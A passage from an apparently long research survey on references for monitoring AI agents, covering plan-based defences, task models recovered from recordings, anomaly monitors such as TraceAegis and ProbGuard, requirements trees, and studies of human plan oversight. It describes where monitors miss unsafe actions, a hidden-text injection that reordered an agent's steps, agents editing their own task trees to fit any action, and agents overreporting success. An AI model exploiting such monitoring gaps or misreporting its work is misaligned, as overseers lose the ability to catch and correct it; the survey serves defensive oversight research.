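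DRIFT completed 30 to 37% of AgentDyn's 60 tasks with the three commercial models. CaMeL completed none, and the undefended agents scored well above DRIFT's rate. Hao Li is the first author of both the DRIFT and AgentDyn papers, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models.

### Choosing what to fix

An overseer can rely on CaMeL's program because nothing the agent reads can change it. DRIFT is weaker because what the agent reads can prompt a change, and a language model decides whether to accept it. *PlanGuard* (2026) has a similar weakness. It derives a set of expected actions from the user's instruction alone, so an attacker's text cannot affect that set, but a second stage permits other actions that don't appear malicious, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

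If a plan can be revised, its overseer also needs the original for comparison, as with CUGA FLO's changeable diagrams. The list of approved additions may be the most useful thing to read after a run, because it shows what the planner failed to foresee.

A plan could fix only the steps that send, pay or delete, and leave the assistant free to add steps that read. DRIFT's categories partly support this, but reading the payroll folder is harmless only if its contents don't end up in an e-mail. CaMeL's labels could address that risk, because they would give the interpreter the text's source and its permitted readers.

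For open-ended work, a user can also divide the job into several requests. To find out why supplier costs went up, for example, the user can start with a fixed program that collects and summarises the figures. The user reads the summary and requests the next step, which produces a new program. The reference changes only when the user makes a new request, but a misleading summary can still influence that request, and the user has to stay involved throughout.

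## Task models recovered from recordings of work (Task Model Induction and TraceAegis)

CaMeL derives its plan for a job from the request alone. Most offices have better evidence of how to do the job, because someone has already done it on a computer that could have recorded the work. If a program could turn such recordings into a task model, a company could do without the analyst, the process diagram and the policy document.

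*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Task Model Induction (TMI), which recovers task models from recordings of screens, mouse clicks and key presses. The models resemble Annett's trees, since every node has a goal and a rule for ordering the subtasks beneath it.

### From mouse clicks to a tree

Suppose a clerk pays three supplier invoices one morning, all for less than 5,000 euros, and breaks off twice to plan a colleague's farewell party. TMI uses language models to process the recording in five steps:

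1. For each event, a model compares the screenshots before and after it and writes down what the event did, to which document and in which program. A click at a certain point on the screen turns out to have opened invoice 4471.
2. The program groups events into actions ("enter the order number") and actions into activities ("find the purchase order"). It looks for actions by reading backwards, because only later events confirm that a document has reached its new state. It looks for activities by reading forwards, because the preceding events show when the clerk took up a new aim.
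3. It sorts the activities into tasks. Each task has a short profile with a summary and recurring names, such as a supplier or a file. An activity joins the closest task or starts a new one, and a final pass merges tasks that have the same goal. The invoices end up as one task even though the party interrupted them.
4. For each task it builds two trees separately. A goal tree divides the objective into subgoals. A control-flow tree arranges the same activities using sequences, "for each" loops and "while" loops. A "for each" loop needs at least two matching repetitions on different items, and a "while" loop needs a condition that ends it.
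5. It merges the two trees. Here the goal tree might have one branch per invoice where the control-flow tree has a single loop. The merged tree keeps the loop and puts the subgoals inside it. Where the control-flow tree has only a flat sequence, the merged tree keeps the order and takes its divisions from the goal tree.

For the clerk's morning, the merged tree might be:

```
Suppliers have their money     for each of 4471, 4472, 4473
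├── Amount owed is known        sequence: fetch the invoice,
│                               open the order, compare
├── Payment has gone out        pay
└── Record is complete          file
```

An ordinary program checks both trees from step 4, for example by confirming that every activity has a place in them, and sends any faults back for repair. An agent's log needs less interpretation than a screen recording because each tool call, with its result, already counts as one activity. TMI can therefore start at step 3.

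### What the tests measured

Jiang and colleagues used 38 recorded sessions of people doing 15 professional tasks, totaling 42.8 hours, and 195 runs by coding agents. To test step 3, they cut up the human sessions and shuffled together pieces from 2 to 15 tasks. TMI's sorting scored 0.974 for agreement with the true sorting, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This is a strong result because nearly all the pairs of tasks shared a program. However, real work may mix tasks more finely than this test did.

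The trees were less accurate. A language model acting as judge compared each node's description of its steps with the recording and accepted 74.9%, against 30.3% for the best competing method, which writes a summary of the workflow. These figures are the share of descriptions accepted, although the paper describes the 74.9% as the share of observed steps reconstructed. A judge from another company accepted 87.8% and 68.6% respectively, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge. In about a quarter of the nodes, the stricter judge found a step or detail that the recording didn't contain. The test used only the human sessions, so the quality of trees from agent runs is unknown.

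Another test measured whether the trees were useful as instructions. A program turned one successful demonstration of each kind of task into a reusable guide, or "skill", for a small agent. The agent solved 18.57% of new tasks with skills based on TMI's trees, 14.29% with the strongest alternative, and 8.57% without any skill. The paper's abstract reports the gain over the strongest alternative, about four percentage points, as a 30% improvement.

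Jiang and colleagues mention auditing as a use for the trees, but they did not test TMI as a monitor. They never compared a new run with a tree to check whether the resulting verdict was right.

### A recording has no branches

Any procedure can be built from sequence, choice and repetition. TMI leaves out choice because, as Jiang and colleagues explain, a recording shows the path somebody took and usually gives no sign of the alternatives. All three of the clerk's invoices were below the approval limit, so the tree above has no approval step. If a monitor used it on an invoice for 8,400 euros, the verdicts would be:

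| What the agent does | Verdict | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the invoice, gets approval, pays | Approval not covered | Yes |
| Matches the invoice and pays without approval | Fits | No |
| Asks the supplier for a missing order number, matches, gets approval, pays | E-mail and approval not covered | Yes |

The only run without a warning is the one that breaks the rule.

Order causes a similar problem. If the clerk always opened the invoice before the purchase order, the tree records that sequence, and TMI has no operator for "either order will do". When TMI merges the trees, it instructs the language model to put in the goal layer only orderings that hold no matter who does the work. One recording can't show which orderings those are, so the model has to rely on general knowledge of how offices work.

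More recordings would help, but they don't settle what the rule is. Suppose one recording has a 3,200-euro invoice without approval and another has an 8,400-euro invoice with approval. The limit could be anywhere between the two amounts, or approval might depend on the supplier. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) gives an example from a grid game with holes in the floor. A program derived a safety rule from two successful runs and two that ended in a hole. The rule separated the four runs correctly but was still spurious. After another run and a revised rule, the player avoided the two holes in the data but fell into a third.

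### TraceAegis and departures from earlier runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) monitors an agent by learning a model from recordings of its normal runs and flagging new runs that depart from that model. The method needs only the log of tool calls with their inputs and results, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can collect, so it works even if the company can't see the agent's instructions or reasoning.

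One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks a triage tool which departments to recommend, and then gets a checklist from each department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it may contact orthopaedics before psychiatry in one run and after it in another. TraceAegis arranges the tools in levels according to where they appear in the runs. Since the two departments occur in both orders, they go on the same level, and the program splits the run into two units:

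```
keywords → triage → orthopaedics
keywords → triage → psychiatry
```

This simple decomposition lets the monitor tolerate harmless changes of order. A language model then writes a rule for each kind of unit. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain did in another, the rule lists both as conditions for visiting orthopaedics. For a new run, the monitor checks whether each unit has occurred before and then whether the patient's symptoms match the unit's conditions. A run that calls orthopaedics before triage fails the structural check, and one that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails the check on conditions.

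Liu and colleagues built a hospital scenario and a company purchasing scenario, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs had new, malicious sequences of calls. The rest had familiar sequences with a wrong connection, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal hospital runs and 93% of the abnormal purchasing runs. Without the learned rules, the same model caught 78% and 76%. Splitting runs into units mattered most. Without it, accuracy on the hospital runs fell from 96.5% to 70.8%.

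The published precision and accuracy are consistent with a test that had equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, in which about 3% of normal hospital runs and 7% of normal purchasing runs set off an alarm. In practice, abnormal runs are much rarer. If the hospital agent sees 1,000 patients a day and one run is abnormal, a 3% rate would produce about 30 false alarms and at most one real one. With Gemma-3-27B, the weakest of the five language models, more than a third of normal hospital runs would set off an alarm. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites another detector based on agent traces that flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

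The researchers also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in code. It caught 132 of 140 attacks that disrupted the agent's normal sequence of steps. In one of these attacks, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. The researchers give no false alarm rate for this trial. All three agents they tested follow largely fixed workflows, which makes departures much easier to recognise than in open-ended work.

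### ProbGuard and the probability of trouble

A monitor can also use past runs to estimate where the current one is heading. In *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as AgentSpec, experts define what is unsafe, and only the probabilities come from recordings. The paper's example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

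The program reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of these facts is a state. The program then counts how often one state follows another. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, so the estimated probability is 31/184, or about 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

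For the household agent, the program adds 1 to the count of every transition that experts consider possible. If the agent left a state 30 times and one of the three possible next states never occurred, that next state gets a probability of 1/33, about 3%. This makes an unseen path unlikely but not forbidden, which is more sensible than raising an alarm automatically.

The monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and steps in if this falls below a threshold. Suppose that after fetching an invoice, an agent matched it to the order in 80% of past runs and paid without matching it in the other 20%, which experts consider unsafe. The probability of staying safe is then 0.8. The monitor does nothing if the threshold is 0.7, but if it is 0.9, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the agent fetches an invoice, including the 80% of runs in which the agent was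 about to match it. The estimate depends only on the agent's current state, so careful and careless runs get the same warning until they reach different states.

The driving tests show how much the threshold matters. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned a chain from 30 runs for each scenario in a driving simulator, whose software does not use a language model. The monitor gave some warning before every violation in seven scenarios:

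| Threshold for staying safe | Warning before the violation | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

At the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead, too late to be useful. A monitor that flags every safe drive is also useless, even if its warnings come early.

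For a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, safety and task completion also depended on what happened after a warning. Without monitoring, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping it whenever the probability fell below 0.9 cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of its tasks. When the agent instead received an explanation of the risk and a chance to reconsider, it behaved unsafely in 14.1% of runs and completed 47.7% of its tasks. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also acknowledge that, for many of these models, a formal guarantee would require far more than 30 runs.

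### Usual behaviour and intended behaviour

ProbGuard gets its standard from experts, so frequent bad behaviour in the recordings raises the estimated risk rather than becoming acceptable. TMI and TraceAegis have no separate standard. Their models describe what people or agents did, and an overseer who uses them as a reference has to assume that the recorded behaviour was correct.

Suppose the clerks at a company mostly stopped comparing bank accounts years ago, because most suppliers are familiar and the comparison is tedious. Only five of 100 recorded payments include it. TraceAegis summarises rules under instructions to keep conditions that appear in most instances and remove outliers, so the comparison could easily be dropped. An agent that skips it and pays a fraudster's new account would then fit the model, as the other 95 payments do, while an agent that compares the accounts would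 look unusual.

Rare but necessary steps can disappear in the same way. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) removes activities that make up less than about 2% of the events in a log, and describes the constraints it mines as "normative". Such filters are useful because logs are full of one-off digressions. But a referral to a supervisor may also happen once in a hundred cases, and it can't be distinguished from a digression by frequency alone.

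Recordings also contain mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found that people corrected errors in 89% of the human sessions and repeated work needlessly in 84%. TMI is meant to faithfully represent what happened, so a clerk who mistypes an order number three times may leave a "while" loop in the tree. The loop is useful for studying how people work, but an overseer should not expect an agent to repeat it.

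Collecting successful and failed runs together does not solve this. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turn agent logs from both kinds of run into small diagrams of which action may follow which. On one benchmark, a single diagram covered every step of runs by four different language models. This would be useful to overseers because the reference might still work after a change of model. But a diagram that includes action sequences from failed runs can't show by itself that a new run is going wrong. To predict failures, Cho and colleagues needed labels showing which runs had failed. With these labels, their best predictor ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 94% of the time.

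Usual behaviour still has some value as a reference, because recordings capture many sensible things that experienced staff do and no manual mentions. A hijacked agent also tends to do something its earlier runs never did, which is why TraceAegis performs well on attacks. Its alarms are best treated as a reason to review a run rather than as findings of fault, since unusually careful work can trigger them too.

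### What a reviewer can repair

In *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues (2025) distinguish the log, the model a program derives from it, and the actual process. The log may lack parts of the process and contain exceptions to it. Their system therefore lets experts describe the work in ordinary language, before or after they see a first model. A language model turns the description into rules, such as "payment only after approval", and the program derives the model again from both the log and the rules.

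This can repair gaps in the log, but the clerks' habit is a different problem. A perfect model of the company's actual process would also lack the comparison of bank accounts, because the clerks don't make it. The reviewer has to know what the company intended:

| Fault in the recovered tree | Repair | What the reviewer must know |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step, because every recorded invoice was small | Add the step and its condition | The approval limit |
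| A fixed order where either would do | Allow both orders | Which step depends on which |
| A loop for correcting a mistyped number | Delete it | That it was a mistake |
| No comparison of bank accounts | Add the step | The risk it guards against |

The last fault is the hardest to notice because neither the tree nor the recording shows it. A reviewer who has paid invoices at the same company for years may share the habit, so someone outside the team should probably approve the tree, with the payment rules at hand.

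Reviewing a tree takes a fair amount of work, because TMI produced about 20 goal nodes per session and some descriptions are wrong, so the reviewer also needs the recording. It makes sense to start at the top, since in Jiang and colleagues' analysis 83% of the nodes under a parent with the wrong scope failed too, compared with 24% elsewhere. Running TMI again on the same recording can give a different tree, so the company should keep the approved version and not regenerate it.

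People can also review failures instead of normal work. *AgentGuard* (2026) derives rules for coding agents from reviewed failed runs. Such rules can prohibit a bad habit once a reviewer has recognised it as a failure. However, they cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened. If no fraudster has yet exploited the missing comparison, the clerks' payments will all be recorded as successes.

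## Building a requirements tree with the user (Scalable Interactive Oversight)

A reviewer can repair a recovered tree only if somebody knows what the work was meant to achieve, and often nobody can describe that in full. For example, someone who asks a coding agent for a recipe-sharing website has no recordings or policy document, and has probably never considered what should happen when two members post the same recipe. The agent will build a website anyway, with far more code than the person can check.

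Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want, have long handled work that people can't judge as a whole by dividing it into parts that people can judge.

### Parts small enough to judge

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method called iterated amplification. In one example, a person compares two designs for a public transit system by dividing the question into smaller ones about usefulness, cost and risk. Copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round.

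In their experiments, a hand-written program divided five puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, so the results don't show whether people can divide real tasks. Training also discards the tree. The finished model answers in one go and may reach its answer through quite different steps, so its overseer has no decomposition to compare it with.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a model summarised a book in about 200 short sections, then summarised groups of summaries until only one remained. People could judge each summary against its immediate input without reading the book, and could use the resulting tree to trace a doubtful claim back to the original passage.

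Both methods depend on correct parts combining into a correct whole, and Wu and colleagues give an example where this fails. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A judge given only that passage might well accept the model's answer. Readers' ratings for summaries of 40 whole books were lower than the ratings for any of the separate subtasks, because errors accumulated on the way up the tree.

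Decomposition can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point about using AI to automate safety research, but leaves open whether the parts of such research are easier to judge.

### Small decisions about a website

Scalable Interactive Oversight, a method from February 2026, applies decomposition before the work begins. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, use it to turn a short request for a website into a requirements document, in four steps:

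1. A language model draws up a tree with five branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), business rules, and user experience.
2. It takes the leaves one at a time and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
3. It summarises the answers for that leaf, adds them to a running record of preferences, and revises the rest of the tree to suit.
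4. When no leaves remain, it writes the document.

Part of the tree for the recipe website might look like this (the example is invented):

```
Recipe-sharing website
├── Core functions
│   ├── Who may post recipes?       anyone / approved members
│   └── How do people search?       rank: ingredient, time, diet
└── Business rules
    └── What if a recipe is a copy? allow / warn / block
```

If the user chooses approved members, the model can add a leaf about who approves them. The user never has to think about the whole website at once.

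This tree differs from Annett's in two ways that matter for monitoring. Its leaves are decisions about the result, and it has no rule for ordering the work. It also stops dividing a subject when the user can answer or runs out of patience, whereas Annett and Duncan stop when the expected loss is acceptable, so a risky subject may get only one easy question.

### How much of the intention reached the document

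To measure alignment, Zhou and colleagues needed to know what the user wanted. They had language models write a requirements document for each of a set of real websites, and this document served as the user's hidden intention. DeepSeek-R1 simulated the user, with access to the document but behaving like a non-expert. Another model then checked what share of the hidden requirements were met by the new document produced with this simulated user.

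They compared the method on 37 cases with ordinary dialogue and with coding tools that wrote a document straight from the request:

| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary dialogue | Requirements tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The 54% improvement in the abstract is the relative gain over dialogue with Gemini, where dialogue did worse than asking the user no questions. The gain over Google's coding tool is 19%, and with Claude the tree beat the coding tool by only two percentage points. Even the best documents missed a third of the requirements.

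The tree also led to better finished websites. Claude Opus 4.5 built sites from the documents and then judged them. Sites based on the tree met 66% of the requirements, compared with 34% for sites based on documents written without questions. Among the sites that could be put online, human judges also preferred the ones based on the tree.

The simulated user is a reasonable stand-in for someone answering multiple-choice questions. It agreed with human annotators about 68% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (about 72%). But it started with a complete set of requirements, which a real person with a vague wish doesn't have. The only test with a real user has the same limitation, because the researchers supplied the requirements. In that test, one non-expert worked through ten cases, and the documents improved as the person answered more questions.

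The questions can miss requirements, as happened in one of those ten cases, a tool that warns when a website becomes slow. In one exchange, the user accepted the model's recommendations on how sensitive the alerts should be and what counts as slow, and made a separate choice only about which regions to cover. The resulting user-experience section left out two requirements, access for other programs and a command-line tool. An overseer who later reads such a document would also want to know which requirements the user chose and which the user only accepted on the model's recommendation.

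#### Training the model to ask better questions

Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to conduct the interview. In one version, the reward came only from the simulated user, and the model lost points in proportion to the share of answers that were "don't care". The average alignment score rose from 0.527 to 0.536, but on the three branches left out of training it fell from 0.500 to 0.487. A second version added rewards for agreement with the hidden intention, which raised the overall average to 0.559 and the average for those three branches to 0.518.

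The trained model also needed fewer exchanges, which users will probably welcome. But penalising "don't care" answers could weaken oversight. People often don't care about backups until they lose data, so the model may learn to avoid questions that a careful analyst would insist on. The experiment didn't test for this.

### Supervising the coding agent with the finished document

Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping the document in use while the coding agent works, but they leave building and testing this to future work. The model that interviewed the user would act as the user's proxy. It would send faulty code back to the coding agent and reopen the requirements when the agent's work goes beyond them.

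The document works as a reference only if a monitor can check each requirement. In another of the real-user cases, the document for a university website limits the site to three levels of information and requires a backup at least every 24 hours, both of which a program can check. It also requires a professional design that builds trust, which somebody has to judge. The interview could help by prompting the user for an example or a threshold whenever an answer is too vague to test.

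The proposed loop sends unrequested work back to the requirements stage, where the easiest way to remove the mismatch is to add the new feature to the document. If the proxy can do that alone, the coding agent can change its own reference by building features the user didn't request. Changes to the document therefore need the same safeguards as Wang and Lu's editable record: the user's approval and a copy of the earlier version.

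The alignment score doesn't detect additions, because it counts only how many of the hidden requirements a document meets. A document that meets all of them and adds twenty others still scores 1. For example, the university document names a commercial security service, although the printed part of the conversation includes no question about it. A user who never reads that line may end up paying for the service. To catch additions, a monitor would also have to check that each feature in the code has a requirement behind it.

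Even then, the document would describe the website and say little about how the agent may build it:

| What the coding agent does | Verdict from the document |
|---|---|
| Builds four levels of menus | Deviates |
| Adds a newsletter that nobody requested | Not covered |
| Copies real student records to test the search page | Not covered |
| Delivers a site that meets every requirement | Fits |

The student records could leak even if the finished site is perfect. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks in office-style work by agents, found that 97% of 4,461 unsafe runs passed their completion checks. The benchmark deliberately exposes agents to risks, so unsafe runs are probably rarer in ordinary work. Even so, a completed task is poor evidence that the agent worked safely. The requirements tree would need an accompanying set of limits on the agent's actions, of the kind Vicente proposed.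 Zhou and colleagues say the method is not meant for safety-critical work.

### Trees that agents write for themselves

Many agents now decompose their own tasks while they work, without interviewing the user. In *ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), each node of the tree is a language-model agent with one subgoal. It can act, reason, or create further nodes and choose whether they run in sequence, as fallbacks for one another, or as a group of independent subgoals. To put wine and juice on a coffee table, for example, the agent creates one subgoal for each drink and searches room by room.

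A 72-billion-parameter model met the full goal on 31% of 100 simulated household tasks with the tree and 13% with a single chain of steps. Adding two kinds of memory to both methods raised these rates to 61% and 31%. A 7-billion-parameter model without memory did worse with the tree (2%) than with the chain (7%), so decomposing a task helps only if the model can handle the decomposition.

These results measure how well the agent works, but a tree can help with the work without being a good standard for judging it. Suppose an agent investigating supplier costs writes the subgoal "compare the pay of purchasing staff" and then opens the payroll folder. The action fits its tree. An agent that writes and edits its own tree can make almost any action fit, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

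The agent also reports its own success. In ReAcTree, a node counts as successful when its agent declares the subgoal done. A group of independent subgoals succeeds if most of them do, so the parent node can report success when only two of three objects reach the table. In their tests, Choi and colleagues checked the simulator's goal conditions instead of relying on these reports.

The tree is still useful as a record of what the agent intended. An overseer who asked for a cooked potato slice in the fridge can notice before the work starts that no subgoal mentions cooking, but only by comparing the tree with the request. A sensible-looking tree is also only weak reassurance, because only four of the 39 failures that Choi and colleagues analysed came from missing or wrong subgoals. The others came from vague instructions, poor searches and mistakes in carrying out the steps.

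In *TaReD*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) arranged 457 tools from nine applications into a fixed hierarchy before any task began. The agent explores this hierarchy as it divides its task into a tree of subtasks, so that the subtasks match what the tools can do. It completed 69.3% of difficult tasks in the AppWorld benchmark, compared with 51.3% for a single chain of steps. When the researchers kept the task tree but replaced the hierarchy with a short list of tools chosen in advance, the result fell to 51.3%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the hierarchy.

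That map has a version number, and the agent can't rewrite it to suit a task. A monitor could use it to detect that an agent with an e-mail task has moved into the payment tools. The monitor couldn't determine whether the payment was justified, because the map describes what the tools can do, not what the user wants. The task tree does describe what the user wants, but the agent writes it, revises it and judges when it is complete.

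A requirements tree built with the user is more independent than an agent's own tree because the user supplies the answers, but it is not fully independent because a model chooses the questions and the options. Like this tree, a plan that a separate model makes from the request alone is independent of what the agent later reads, but it contains only what the user thought to say in the request.

### Requirements that pass separately and do harm together

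Suppose a company requires its supplier website to pay approved invoices the same night and to let suppliers update their own bank details. The coding agent implements both requirements correctly, and each passes its test. Together they let a thief with one supplier's password change the bank details in the afternoon and receive the supplier's money by morning.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of this. If a forbidden capability requires two others at once, two agents that have one each can reach it together, though neither can alone. Checking each part separately therefore can't guarantee that the whole is safe, but the proof doesn't show how often harm results.

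*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often add-on "skills" that people install in agents are safe individually but risky together. After human review of a scanner's warnings about such pairs, the researchers estimated that about 18% were real, which implies some 14,000 risky pairs in a single registry. Checking one skill at a time misses all of these, while checking pairs produces about four false warnings for each real one.

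Software engineers have long known this problem as feature interaction, and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points to testing combinations as one response. But 40 requirements already make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. For the supplier website, it would be easier to add a condition on the whole system, such as no payment to a new account until the supplier confirms the change. However, someone has to think of the danger before they can add the condition, and an interview that covers one leaf at a time gives the user little reason to think of it.

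### Requirements that only a draft reveals

The owner of the recipe website may answer every interview question honestly, then try to cook from the first version and realise that nobody can read the recipes from across a kitchen. She had no reason to think of that requirement until then.

Wu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with mystery novels, where the summary of an early chapter may omit a detail that becomes important only near the end. In the requirements tree, an early "don't care" can likewise remove later questions. Zhou and colleagues also warn that accumulated preferences may amplify an early misunderstanding. Their tests can't measure how often requirements emerge late, because the hidden document never changed.

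The user could instead look at a rough draft after the first few branches and then reopen earlier answers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests that some already work this way. It describes oversight that begins during configuration and planning, continues through verification, and changes along the way. The monitor then has to judge each piece of code by the version of the requirements tree in force when the agent wrote it, as with CUGA FLO's changing policies.

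## What human overseers do with a written plan or task record

All the references described so far rely on people to approve the plan, look at the actions it doesn't cover, and accept or refuse changes to it. A written reference might improve these decisions, because the overseer no longer has to remember how the job should go. It might also just make people more comfortable with the agent.

### Six errands with a planning agent

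*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by today's standards. It first wrote a plan of numbered steps and sub-steps, then turned each main step into one tool call.

The researchers varied how much control participants had over the plan and its execution. Some could add, delete, split and rewrite steps before the agent started, while others had to take the plan as it was. During execution, some saw each proposed call and could accept it, comment on it or replace it, while for others the agent ran by itself. Each of the four combinations had its own group. All participants also said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

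Three of the six original plans were correct and three had flaws. In the table, trust counts as justified if a person trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one, and the ranges cover the four groups:

| Task | Original plan | Justified trust or distrust | Correct results, no involvement | Correct results, involvement in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change money | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 13% |
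| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% | 22% |

In every group, people judged about half of the plans correctly, the same score they would have gotten by trusting all six original plans. Being able to edit the plans made no difference to their score.

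In the money task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent made only one call per step, so it left one out. Comparing the plan with the request would not have revealed the flaw, because both transactions were in the plan. To see it, a reader had to remember the tutorial's rule of one action per step. Splitting the step would have fixed the flaw, but only 10 to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result. A program that counted the tool calls each step needed could have caught the problem before the agent started.

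Editing also damaged good plans. In the alarm task, correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82% when people could change the plan. Checking individual calls clearly helped only in the Japan task, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Correct results in that task rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. Across all six tasks, no form of involvement reliably improved the results, and people who were more involved felt less confident and found the work more demanding.

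A good plan was also a poor predictor of the run's result. Of 717 runs that started from a high-quality plan, 235 produced a wrong result, mostly because the agent entered wrong values or failed to produce a valid call.

The experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about workplaces. The three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that a pilot group had rated riskier, so the type of task may explain part of the difference. Participants earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan and each correct result, and no real money was at stake in the tasks. One wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". A clerk who has to answer for lost payments would probably read more carefully. But He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they were clear and orderly and covered most of the request, and newer models write even more convincingly.

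The participants were also judging a plan the agent had written for itself. An overseer who had written a task model beforehand could compare the plan with it, and the experiment doesn't show how well people would do with that reference.

### A record of what must be true

A list of steps has another drawback for an overseer, which is that it describes what the agent will try to do and leaves open what has changed as a result. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, give the example of postponing a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight booking must stay as it is. Their system, the Task Virtual Machine or TaskVM, keeps a record of these requirements for agents that operate ordinary programs through the screen. Partway through the job, the record might look like this (the days are invented):

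| Object | Desired | Preserved | Observed on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing in the calendar | Thursday | | Thursday |
| Date in the team announcement | Thursday | | Wednesday |
| Flight booking | | Friday, 9.40 | Friday, 9.40 |

The task is complete only when the observed state matches everything in the "desired" and "preserved" columns:

valid ⇔ (observed ⊨ desired) ∧ (observed ⊨ preserved)

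The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". Here the announcement still has the old date, so the task is unfinished even if the agent completed every step of its plan without an error message.

The user can edit the desired values directly, and the runtime turns each edit into mouse clicks and key presses. Even if the agent reports success, an edit counts as carried out only after a separate call to a language model confirms it from a fresh screenshot. That call doesn't include the agent's reasoning. If the user changes the goal during a run, the runtime gives the task a new version number and discards any action the agent was still preparing under the old one.

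TaskVM also shows the user which actions it can undo. It can reverse some actions completely, such as filling in a draft. For others it can only compensate, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken announcement. It marks actions such as a settled payment as irreversible, so that users don't expect "roll back" to undo everything.

A record of states accepts steps in any order, which spares the overseer many false alarms of the kind Suchman filmed. But it misses faults that a task model would catch. An agent that pays an invoice and gets the approval afterwards reaches the same final state as one that asks first, and reading the payroll folder doesn't change the record at all. The record also covers only the objects that somebody thought to list, and only what the screen displays. As Yang and colleagues point out, a new date on a booking page doesn't prove that the airline has processed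 the change.

#### Does the record help?

TaskVM met every applicable condition in 21 of 36 automated tasks. An agent that acted directly on the request did so in 18, and one that wrote a plan first did so in 17. All three used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences of three or four tasks could easily be due to chance, and TaskVM took more than twice as long as either alternative. Its clearest advantage was in recovery. It restored an earlier state in four of six trials, and the other two agents never did.

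In a second test, 37 people supervised replayed agent runs, once through TaskVM and once through a chat window beside a view of the screen. They rated their trust at 5.5 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.4 with chat, and their control over recovery at 5.6 and 4.6. Eleven people used the rollback function with TaskVM, and two used it with chat.

It is much less clear that participants understood more. They answered 85% of questions about the state of the task correctly with TaskVM and 73% with chat, but only eight people answered such questions in both conditions, too few for a reliable comparison. When participants had to step in and correct the agent, 18 of 35 had succeeded by the end of the task with TaskVM, the same as with chat.

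Yang and colleagues treat these equal rates as a check that the replays were fair to both interfaces. But the score depends on what the participants did, so it is also the study's most direct measure of how well they oversaw the agent. Oddly, no participant succeeded with both interfaces, although about nine would be expected to by chance. The way the researchers assigned tasks may have influenced the score more than the participants' skill did.

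TaskVM increased people's trust, but there is no good evidence that it improved their judgement. The study compared TaskVM with a chat window, so it doesn't show whether people oversee an agent better with a record of states than with a list of steps. Fourteen participants later came back to try TaskVM with a live agent on their own tasks, but most of them had already found it easier than chat.

### Pace, attention and the agent's own terms

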